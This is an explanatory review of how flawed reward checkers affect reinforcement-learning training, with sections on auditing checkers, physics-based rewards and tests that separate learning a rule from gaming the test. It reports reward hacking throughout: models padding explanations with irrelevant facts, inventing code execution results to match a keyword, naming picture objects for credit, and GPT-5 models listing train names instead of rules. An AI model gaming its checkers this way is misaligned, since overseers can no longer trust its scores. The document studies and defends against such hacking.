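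A language model reads the policy, the request and the decision, then explains the decision in a few sentences. Precision P is the share of the cited facts that matter. Recall R is the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excess length or naming the wrong decision, the true score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One of the flawed checkers instead rewards sufficiency, which is how fully the cited facts determine the decision. In the example below, the policy blocked a request because of exactly three facts. The true scores follow from the formula, and the checker's scores are illustrative.

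| Explanation | True score | Sufficiency checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the three facts | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cites two of them | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Cites all ten facts | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Cites nothing | 0 | 0.5 |

Selection error is the probability that the checker scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counting as half an error. These four explanations form six pairs. The checker gives the first and third explanations the same score and wrongly scores the third above the second, so its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25.

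The signed gap is the average of the checker's score minus the true score, here about +0.23. A positive gap means the checker scores too high on average (the paper's term for this is "optimistic"), and a negative gap means it scores too low. Adding 0.3 to every checker score would change the gap but not the selection error or GRPO's advantages.

Ties and reversals are worth counting separately, although the study's measure combines them, because a tie gives training no direction while a reversal favors the worse explanation. A checker that looks only at whether the explanation names the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, mainly because it gave good and bad explanations the same score. A checker that reversed half of all pairs would have almost the same selection error but would be much more dangerous.

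### Seven flawed checkers

Arunkumar and colleagues audited their checkers on prepared explanations for 60 requests. The explanations ranged from precise ones to those that cited every fact or only irrelevant facts. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker, while the exact checker recorded the true score without affecting training.

Where a table cell has two values, they come from two runs. Every run started with a true score of 0.731, measured on policies the model never trained on. The selection errors and gaps come from a second audit, on the kinds of policy used in training.

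| Checker | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with no update | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
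| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related facts | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy, one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score reached 0.940 on the test policies while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations by citing more facts. One late explanation cited eight facts, of which only three mattered, and the checker gave it 1.00 although its true score was 0.55. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding. Rewarding recall alone had the same effect, because recall doesn't penalize irrelevant facts either.

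The outcome-only checker saturated because nearly every explanation named the right decision and earned full reward. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight explanations in the group had the same score, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Its true score drifted to 0.714, while training on the exact reward reached an average of 0.871.

The noisy checkers randomly flip each fact between cited and not cited. With ten facts, a 15% chance of flipping each one corrupts about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A 5% chance did little harm, but the higher rates left the model worse than before training.

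The last three checkers often gave the wrong score, but this did little harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. In one policy, deleting a single rule changed 10% of all decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042. Runs with these checkers finished close to the exact ones, except that one run with the checker that confuses related facts finished 0.065 below their average.

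The team fitted the loss of true score, compared with training on the exact reward, to a simple formula:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update

They found β = 1.81 for generous checkers and 0.77 for strict ones, and they advise designers to err on the side of strictness. The runs in the table only weakly support that advice. The sufficiency checker and 15% noise have similar selection errors and lowered the true score by about the same amount (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). Sufficiency has the steeper slope because the score fell over fewer updates, but a designer cares about the total drop.

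### What held up in a second implementation

The team rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight other configurations, using two language models. Training on the sufficiency checker gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drops were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore flag a dangerous checker, but it can't predict how much training on that checker will lower the true score.

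The evidence for strictness is stronger in these runs. In one matched setup, performance fell by 0.122 with the recall checker and by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with the sufficiency checker, but by only 0.018 and 0.012 with 15% noise. With the outcome-only checker, it fell by 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in the other, so a model that gets almost no learning signal can still drift far.

The team also adapted 14 real access policies, and the audit found the same pattern, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only checker. The training runs on these policies were uninformative because the model already did well, and even the exact reward produced no update in 85 of 150 steps.

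In a separate test on five of the real policies, the model that had learned to pad cited nearly every fact but still got the highest average F1 of any version, 0.779, because its high recall made up for its low precision. Even a sound measure of quality can hide a hack when it combines its parts into one number, so designers should also look at the parts separately.

### Random and systematic errors

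*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors in language model training and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

A random error doesn't depend on anything in the output except whether it is right. Suppose a checker passes 20% of wrong outputs and fails 20% of right ones at random. Right outputs then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so right outputs keep an advantage of 0.6. In general, the advantage is

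J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

As long as J is positive, random errors mostly slow training down. In one of the studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

A checker's systematic error depends on some feature of the output, and a model can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began with it and still got most of the arithmetic right. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented the result of running it. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6%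 with "python", against 85.6% with a correct checker.

Another of these experiments is relevant to physical rewards, which often allow some numerical error. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy rose and then stalled. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to earn the reward. The team then accepted only close answers on one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it produced a worse final result.

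For example, suppose the right answer is 100 and the model is uncertain. If the checker accepts 90 to 110, the model does best by aiming for 100, but if it accepts only 100 to 110, the model does better by aiming for 105. A designer who widens a residual limit to allow for noise should therefore check that the accepted range is centred on the right value.

The kind of error a checker tends to make also depends on what it tests. Gupta and Joshi find that programs that compare an answer with a known solution err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Programs that test a proxy property, as most physical checks do, also tend to accept wrong outputs. Jitter in an optical-flow estimate may cause nearly random errors, but a motionless ball systematically gets a zero residual and is easy to produce.

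However, the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Applying the conclusions to video generators or crystal design is an extrapolation, although the hacks in those fields fit the pattern.

### When an extra check adds a shortcut

Adding another test to fix a weak checker, as designers often do, can backfire. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave models a picture and a question, and trained them to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

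The first reward mainly scored whether the model refused. Refusing scored 6 points more than answering on a risky request and 3 points less on a harmless one, so when the model was unsure, refusing scored higher on average if the chance of risk was above one in three. The second reward changed these scores and added credit for sharing words with a reference answer. The third also rewarded words from a list of things visible in the picture and penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

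The table shows the share of answers that a much larger model, serving as the judge, classified as reward hacking.

| Model size (parameters) | Refusal only | With reference words | With picture words too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The check for picture words increased hacking at every size, although it was meant to make the model look at the picture. A model could earn the extra credit by naming objects without using them to answer the question. The credit grew with the square root of the share of listed words that the answer mentioned. The lists averaged 19 entries, so naming only five earned about half of the maximum credit. The increases are small (2.2 percentage points is about seven answers in a test of 320), but they are more convincing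 because they occurred at every size.

On a different task, answering questions about charts, the team used a large model to judge whether each answer matched the chart. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate reliability, because the task changed along with the checker. The same model also judged answers during training and measured hacking afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers that this model rates highly.

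### An audit for physical checkers

These studies suggest a way to test a physical checker before training. Its value for physical rewards is still unproven because it is inferred from the studies, which mostly involved training language models.

Testing a checker starts with a list of degenerate outputs: still, empty, trivial or out of range. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes collapse to static video as a known failure in reward training and adds a motion score to prevent it. Most of the entries below come from failures described earlier.

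| Checker | Outputs to score first |
|---|---|
| Constant acceleration in a video | A motionless ball, an empty scene, motion slowed to a crawl, a ball passing through the floor |
| Energy above the hull | A repacked pure element, a slightly distorted known crystal, a composition with few reference phases, an energy far below the hull |
| Walking reward | Standing still, rocking in place, falling over at once, torque above the motor's rating |
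| Equation residual | A field of zeros, a constant field, values far outside the data |

The designer scores these outputs alongside good ones and counts the ties and reversals. Suppose a good clip has a measured residual of 0.02, while a motionless clip and an empty one both have zero. The checker ranks the good clip below both, so its selection error on those two pairs is 1. The remedy described earlier gives full marks to any residual within the noise (here, below 0.05). It turns both reversals into ties, which lowers the error only to 0.5.

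For some checkers, the designer can do this test on paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, choose the best of several generated videos using a world model, a network that predicts how a video will continue. A low prediction error can mean good physics or merely a scene that is easy to predict. Their method therefore freezes frames from each video into still clips and starts from this score:

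score = prediction error on the still clips − prediction error on the video

This correction helped when the team chose among three candidates. On a test that compares generated videos with real ones, the videos chosen with it scored 44.5 out of 100, compared with 42.9 for the uncorrected error and 40.6 for a random choice. But a still video is identical to its own still clips, so its corrected score is zero. If moving scenes are harder to predict than still ones, as seems likely, most good videos score below zero and therefore below the still video. That may never matter when choosing among three candidates from a good generator, but it could matter a lot if someone trained on the score.

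A list made by hand covers only the failures that someone has thought of, so the designer can also generate several thousand outputs with the untrained system and look at the few with the highest scores. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, shows that a loophole can take little searching to find. In 94 of 100 trials with deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, a random search through prepared templates needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed.

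Ray also repaired the checkers one rule at a time and measured the errors after each change. The arithmetic checker at first accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that number to 28, adding a test for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. A stricter checker can reject valid outputs, so the test set needs to include unusual valid ones, such as a clip in which a falling ball bounces realistically.

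The next step is a short pilot run that measures how often every output in a group gets the same score. Selection error alone can't distinguish saturation from random scoring, but in the access-policy study, the audit and the pilot together pointed to saturation. It also helps to repeat the audit on outputs from later in training, because a checker's errors can change as the agent changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

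Finally, the designer needs a second checker that plays no part in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained small neural networks in a setting where the reward kept rising after correctness began to fall. Correctness could have changed over time in several ways that all fit the same training record, so studying the reward curve more closely would not have revealed the problem.

If the second checker is slow, it can score a small sample, as density functional theory did for the crystals. Using it in training as well can reduce hacking. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated hacking in two tasks by running a strict checker on about a third of the outputs that a weak one had accepted and penalising the hacks it caught. But a checker that affects the reward is no longer independent evidence, so the designer then needs another one for the final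 test. Ideally, that checker also uses different reference data from the reward, which the density functional theory check on the crystals did not.

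## Do physics-based rewards make language models better at physics?

Physics-based rewards can make language models better at physics, depending on what the rewards check. In two studies, models improved with rewards that compared their work with a reference solution to the same problem. Two other studies rewarded features such as units and stated principles, and found no clear improvement over rewarding the right answer.

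### Units, fractions and conservation laws

Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads text and pictures, on 2,268 physics problems with multiple-choice or numerical answers. One run used the five-part reward described earlier, which checks the answer, format, units, fractions and conservation laws. The baseline rewarded only the right answer.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers in every test except PhyX, which is multiple choice. The third and fourth columns compare two runs with the same random seed, and the last column gives the range across three answer-only runs.

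| Test | Before training | Full reward | Answer only | Three answer-only runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX | 73.7 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 77.4–78.0 |
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 23.3 | 32.2 | 32.2–43.4 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 30.4–37.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 45.3–48.0 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 25.0–28.2 |

On PhyX, the full reward leads by three questions in 1,000. The answer-only runs differ from each other by up to six, so this lead is well within the noise. Yang also used PhyX to decide when to stop training.

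The full reward does worse on three of the four open-ended tests, and on PhysReason it ends slightly below the untrained model. The PhysReason result is less certain, because a second judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the full-reward run at 53.5 and the answer-only run at 51.9. Yang suggests that the full reward produces neat answers that are close but wrong, which a lenient judge accepts. But the second judge's largest increase, the 37 points mentioned earlier, went to a larger model that Yang hadn't trained, so its leniency doesn't depend on the physics reward.

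The two olympiad tests, OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A, are better evidence against the full reward, because the model trained with it scored below all three answer-only runs on both. Still, Yang ran the full reward only once and didn't report the second judge's scores for that run on either test.

Yang also planned to add and remove the physics terms one at a time but left those runs to later work. So this study doesn't show whether the units term, the fraction term or the conservation penalty helped or did harm.

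The reward's design plausibly explains the poor results. The total can't exceed 1, so correct answers usually earn the same amount with or without units and fractions, and the extra terms mostly affect how wrong answers rank against each other. In the earlier example, where the right answer is 19.6 newtons, the answer of 42.0 earns 0.45. An answer of 19.8 just misses the 1% tolerance and earns only 0.25, because its working contains no fraction. Yang found that the extra terms changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of answers within groups, and that 87% of those changes were between two wrong answers.

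The conservation penalty applies only to problems with an annotated energy or momentum balance. This problem evidently has none, so the penalty does not catch an answer like 42.0, even though it should. Where the penalty does apply, the published pseudocode compares the final number with the value the balance requires. This largely repeats the answer check with a wider tolerance of 5%, and it does not check the working.

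Yang also argues that an answer-only reward gives the advantages the greatest possible variance. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 for any reward that varies within a group, so this can't explain the difference.

Even the answer-only gains do not come purely from better physics. Yang read 30 of the PhysOlym-A problems that the model solved only after training, and one recurring cause of the earlier failures was that the model never committed to a final answer. The trained model still failed on graduate-level perturbation theory.

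### Principles, units and attention

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, compared several rewards on two much weaker models, Gemma 4 E2B and the 7-billion-parameter Molmo2-O. They trained on 2,000 illustrated PhyX problems and tested on 1,000 others, this time without multiple-choice options. These were the rewards:

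- **Format:** 0.25 for each of four labelled parts, which are the reasoning, answer, unit and physical principle.
- **Accuracy:** a language-model judge's score for the answer, from 0 to 1.
- **Rubric:** 0.50 for the answer, 0.15 for the right principle, 0.10 for the right unit, 0.15 for valid reasoning and 0.08 for format. The total is multiplied by 0.6 if there is no valid reasoning, and long outputs lose up to 0.05.
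- **Attention:** a score for how strongly the model's attention falls on the parts of the picture that aren't white. (Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word.)

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs. A different judge from the one used in training marked the answers. SciBench contains textbook problems that the models hadn't trained on.

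| Training | Gemma, PhyX | Gemma, SciBench | Molmo, PhyX | Molmo, SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Imitating worked examples | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Format | 7.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Format + accuracy | 18.3 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| Format + accuracy + attention | 17.1 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| Rubric | 17.8 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding the right answer. The rubric did about as well as that reward on Gemma and much worse on Molmo, though its PhyX scores on Molmo varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 4.3 points).

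The team also sorted the PhyX problems by the kind of reasoning they require. Rewarding format and accuracy raised Gemma's scores on all six kinds. It raised Molmo's scores on four, but lowered its score on numerical reasoning from 10.4% to 6.8% and on problems with unstated conditions from 8.6% to 6.9%. The rubric raised Molmo's score in mechanics from 7.7% to 9.1% but lowered it in electromagnetism from 6.2% to 1.4%.

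Adding the attention reward raised Molmo's scores from 10.8% to 13.5% on spatial reasoning problems and from 6.9% to 10.9% on problems with unstated conditions, but lowered its score on prediction problems from 13.7% to 10.8%. It lowered Gemma's scores on five of the six kinds of problems.

The gain from the spatial reward evidently doesn't depend on the model attending to the relevant part of the picture. In a control experiment, the team replaced the non-white areas with random regions, and Molmo's accuracy averaged over three tests stayed between 11.4% and 12.1%, compared with 11.5% for the real areas. Adding random noise to the attention map, however, cut accuracy to 6.6% or less, below the 10.7% reached with only the format and accuracy rewards, so a meaningless extra reward can make the model less accurate.

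The training records track the score for each part of the rubric. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and cover only outputs in the required format.

| Part of the rubric | Molmo, start and end of training | Gemma, start and end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Right principle | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Right unit | 0.70, 0.86 | 0.77, 0.88 |
| Valid reasoning | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| Right answer | about 0.06 throughout | 0.26, 0.14 |

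Molmo got better at naming principles and units without getting more answers right, as the theory of easy auxiliary rewards predicts. Gemma's falling answer score is harder to interpret, because its test accuracy rose from 4.7% to 17.8%. The score may have fallen because the correctly formatted outputs early in training came mainly from easier problems.

Within a group, the unit score correlated only weakly with correctness, at 0.24 on Molmo and 0.35 on Gemma. The reasoning score correlated more strongly, at 0.64 and 0.72. But one call to the judge produced all of these scores, so the true correlations may be weaker.

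This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit and principle terms either. The rubric also uses a different prompt for the judge, a length penalty and a deduction for missing reasoning, and any of these could have hurt Molmo's performance.

### Rewarding the right setup

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* starts from a mistake that a unit check would miss. In one problem, a ball slides along a horizontal track and then down a curve into an electric field. A model wrongly gave the two ends of the horizontal track different heights and so got a negative value for the square of a speed. It then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, instead of correcting the heights.

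To catch such errors, the training makes a model write its answer in two parts. The first lists the objects, the constraints, the governing equations and a plan, and the second gives the solution as pseudocode. Three rewards then score the result:

R = 0.4 × modelling + 0.4 × solving + 0.2 × answer

The modelling reward compares the first part with a reference. GPT-4o-mini extracts three kinds of statement from both texts: which law applies to which quantities, which equations share a variable, and which assumptions each equation needs. A program computes an F1 score for each kind, combining precision and recall as in the access-policy study, and averages the three scores.

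The solving reward is the share of unit tests that the pseudocode passes after a small model translates it into Python. The tests check whether the right quantities are conserved, intermediate values agree with the final answer, and outputs respond correctly when inputs change.

The team trained three models, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on two collections of physics problems. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on PhysReason. A problem with several questions can earn partial credit, so the scores aren't comparable with Yang's.

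| Reward | Recall of knowledge | Easy | Medium | Difficult | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 39.5 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| Answer only | 47.3 | 39.1 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 32.8 |
| Modelling + answer | 63.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 17.6 | 44.0 |
| Solving + answer | 66.0 | 47.6 | 36.3 | 24.2 | 45.3 |
| All three | 64.0 | 57.6 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 47.9 |

The combined reward also beat answer-only training on the other two models, by 14.4 and 8.1 points. On the second collection of problems, it gained 3.5 to 9.8 points.

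The team concludes that the solving reward helps most on long derivations and the modelling reward on choosing the right law. The claim about derivations fits the 8-billion-parameter model, but on the smaller model the solving reward led by only 0.8 points on difficult problems. The claim about choosing the right law also depends on the model, since the modelling reward did better on recall in the smaller model (68.0 against 60.7) but the solving reward did better in the larger one. The test set has about 120 problems, or 30 per difficulty level on average, so one problem can change the score for a level by around 3 points.

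Another difference makes the headline gain hard to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the answer-only model on ordinary solutions and their own model on solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten into the two-part format. They tested this difference with another baseline, in which a judge compares each answer with the reference solution:

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Judge with reference | Combined physics reward |
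|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 37.3 |
| Rewritten solutions | 32.9 | 47.9 |

The physics reward gives the higher score in both rows, so the rewritten solutions can't explain its whole advantage. But training on them first accounts for 10.6 points of its final score. The most relevant comparison is missing. It would use a model trained on the rewritten solutions and then rewarded only for right answers. Without it, it is uncertain how much adding physics checks to an answer reward improves the score.

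The trained model also did better on new kinds of problem. It scored 15.2% on 236 olympiad physics problems, against 6.2% for answer-only training. On PHYBench, a set of original problems written by physics students, it scored 10.5%, against 5.8% for answer-only training and 8.7% for the judge with a reference. It also beat answer-only training by 10 percentage points on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

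As the team drew more answers per problem, up to 100, and kept the best, the answer-only model eventually fell below the untrained one, while the model with physics rewards stayed ahead. This suggests that the model with physics rewards could solve some problems that the untrained model rarely solved even with many tries.

The checker has a false-positive rate of 15.8%, mostly because of wrong final simplifications, which the answer reward can catch. Every version of the reward included the answer reward, so the study doesn't show whether a model would exploit the physics rewards if trained on them alone.

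### Grading the solution itself

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (RLVP) trains models to write programs that solve differential equations, so the checker can run the program and measure its error. The team used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 2,048 examples of working code for eight families of equations, then applied GRPO with this reward:

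R = V × exp(−error / 0.05) × exp(−residual mismatch / 2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The error is the relative difference from a reference solution that the model has no access to. An error of 1% gives a factor of 0.82, and an error of 5% gives 0.37.

The residual mismatch measures how far the solution's residual is from the reference's, as a fraction of the reference's residual. A residual below the reference's therefore lowers the score. This avoids the problem described earlier, where physical-field generators received higher rewards for residuals far below those of the simulated data.

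A trivial solution also gets almost no reward. Suppose a program returns zeros everywhere for an equation that zeros satisfy exactly. The residual mismatch is 1, so the residual factor is still 0.61, but the error is 100%, so the accuracy factor is about two billionths.

A program passed a test case if its error was at most 1%. After both stages of training, the three models passed on the first try 63%, 68% and 89% of the time, up from 0%, 0% and 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 24% of the time without any training on the task or a chance to debug its code. The two smaller models could not solve the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, while the largest passed 62% of the time.

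The gain in first-try scores includes the effect of the initial training on working code. A separate comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model shows what the accuracy reward adds. The last row gives the main results for the full reward.

| Reward | Training equations, first try | Training equations, any of 8 tries | Unseen equations, any of 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs | 58% | 76% | 21% |
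| Program runs × accuracy | 71% | 84% | 33% |
| Full reward | 68% | 83% | 57% |

Rewarding accuracy clearly helps, but the effect of the residual factor is less certain. In the last two rows, it appears to add nothing on the training equations and a lot on unseen ones. However, the full reward's figures come from a different comparison, and variation between runs could explain some of the gap.

The unseen set contains ten equations. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 28% of these cases in eight tries, so rewarding only programs that run may have made performance on unseen equations slightly worse. With the full reward, the model's success rate rose from 0% to 100% on the heat equation, a simpler version of a training equation, and on an equation that combines transport, diffusion and a chemical reaction. For the combined equation, the generated program extended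 a method from the training equations to handle all three effects together.

Transfer was uneven, however. The model still struggled with the Korteweg–De Vries equation for shallow-water waves, and with equations that combine only transport and diffusion. The second failure is odd because removing the reaction from a program that handles transport, diffusion and a reaction should take only a small change. The model may have learned how to combine particular pieces of code but not when each applies.

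### Why the results differ

One explanation is that physics rewards help when the answer reward gives too little guidance, for example when every answer in a group is wrong. Yang had little need for this help because the model was already strong and, before training, Yang removed the problems it solved in none or all of 16 attempts. In the world-modelling study, the answer reward alone gave no signal in 30% of the groups, and the solving reward reduced this to 9%.

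However, more guidance doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In the study by Lilienthal and colleagues, correctness alone would have given different scores to answers within 28% of Molmo's groups and 39% of Gemma's. The full rubric did so in 89% and 95%, but accuracy was no better than with the simpler reward. The models also started from very low scores, so a weak starting model doesn't guarantee a benefit either.

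The reward weights don't explain the difference in gains. In Yang's design, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.45, compared with 1 for a right one. In the world-modelling study, a wrong answer can earn 0.8, while a right answer with worthless working earns 0.2. The second design should be much riskier by the usual reasoning about auxiliary rewards, yet it produced the larger gain.

It matters more whether a wrong answer that scores higher is closer to being right. Yang's checks can't ensure this, because a model can add a fraction and a unit such as newtons to any wrong answer. Naming the right principle is also easy when most mechanics problems use one of a few laws. Matching a reference's account of which quantities each law connects is much harder, and a program with a 2% error is closer to being right than one with a 5% error.

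None of the four papers reports a collapse like the nine-token guesses in the mathematics experiments. The clearest sign of trouble is that Molmo improved on units and principles without getting more answers right. The evidence that Yang's reward can be exploited is how it ranks wrong answers, and the paper doesn't show that the trained model started writing neater wrong answers.

The more successful rewards need reference material, which takes away some of the appeal of physical checks. The modelling reward needs a reference description of each problem, and the equation-solving reward needs an accurate numerical solution in advance. These references are available for textbook problems and well-studied equations, but a designer who wants a model to solve new problems may have only the weaker checks.

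## How can we tell whether an agent has learned the rule or only the test?

An agent has learned a rule if it behaves as the rule requires even where the training checker would not detect a violation. An agent that has learned only the test can earn the same scores in training. To tell them apart, you need a situation or a measurement that training didn't include.

Suppose a video generator has trained on falls from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and it correctly shows a ball dropped from 1 metre landing after 0.45 seconds. It may be following the law of gravity, or it may be reproducing the most similar fall from its training clips. A drop from 3 metres can distinguish the two. The ball will land after 0.78 seconds if the generator follows gravity, but after 0.55 seconds if it copies the longest training fall. Covering 3 metres in 0.55 seconds takes twice the real acceleration, but that acceleration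 is still constant, so a residual that only checks for constant acceleration is zero in both cases.

The reward curve can't show whether an agent has learned the rule or only the test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the full training record can't either, even with every prompt, output, score and network parameter. The proof covers checkers that accept every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Training depends only on the scores, so the record is the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. A person who reads the outputs can do better, but only by using outside knowledge of what is correct.

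### Six tests

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What a pass can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter ranges, such as higher drops | Copying of training cases | A shortcut that works at any value, such as a motionless ball |
| Renamed objects | Answers tied to particular names | A list that identifies the same objects by description |
| A different checker | Exploitation of the training checker's own errors | Errors that both checkers share |
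| Changed physical constants, such as weaker gravity | A memorised value of the constant | A separate habit for each familiar value |
| Removal of the reward | Good behaviour that lasts only while a reward supports it | A shortcut that has become a habit |
| Probes of internal representations | A network with no trace of the relevant quantity | A network that contains the quantity but doesn't use it |

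A trained policy usually doesn't receive its reward as an input, so switching off the checker doesn't by itself change the agent's behaviour. To test the effect of removing the constraint reward, a designer has to keep training the agent on the main task without it and see whether the good behaviour lasts.

A different checker can also miss a shortcut if it combines several qualities into one number, as happened with the padded explanations that earned the highest F1. An agent that fails a test may still have learned the rule but misread an unfamiliar input.

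### When the trains change names

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used renaming to test language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a general rule that explains the directions. Here is a very small one:

- Train 0 has a red car and goes east.
- Train 1 has a blue car and goes west.

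A good answer is a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." Some models instead listed the directions of individual trains, such as east for train 0 and west for train 1. A checker that only compares directions accepts both answers.

The team's method, isomorphic perturbation testing, gives every train and car a new name but keeps colours and other attributes the same. The original and renamed puzzles are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. A program then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still works, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

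Some shortcuts were obvious. On one puzzle, GPT-5-mini just listed the eastbound trains. GPT-5 once wrote an apparent rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, but it identified each car by name.

The test set has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. GPT-5-mini can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers, and the team tried three settings:

| Effort | Shortcuts | Puzzles solved with a real rule |
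|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 55% |
| Medium | 32 | 68% |
| High | 84 | 80% |

(The paper's breakdown by tier adds up to 83 for high effort.) Going from low to high effort added about 250 real rules and 84 shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues' suggestion that models may use extra computation to find shortcuts is true of only some of that computation. The shortcuts matter most in the hardest tier, where high effort produced 110 real rules and 59 shortcuts on 250 puzzles. A checker that tested only directions would have reported 68% of those puzzles as solved instead of 44%.

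GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced no shortcuts, and the team concludes that the behaviour is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. However, the team had to assume how companies trained their closed models, and one small model, GPT-5-nano, produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. Both facts weaken the comparison.

The same group's later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* weakens the general claim further. It covers 56 models and effort settings, of which 30 produced no shortcuts. These include GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the latter of which found a real rule in 81% of the puzzles. Eight of the nine entries with ten or more shortcuts were OpenAI models. More effort does not always lead to more shortcuts, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B produced 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high.

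The leaderboard uses the same puzzles and comes from the same group, so it broadens the finding but doesn't independently replicate it. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones tested. Even so, it seems that some models developed this habit and others, apparently trained in similar ways, did not.

### Changing only the checker

Helff and colleagues' training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. One checker compared directions on the original puzzle, and the other compared them after renaming.

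In the run with the original names, the training score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The training score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

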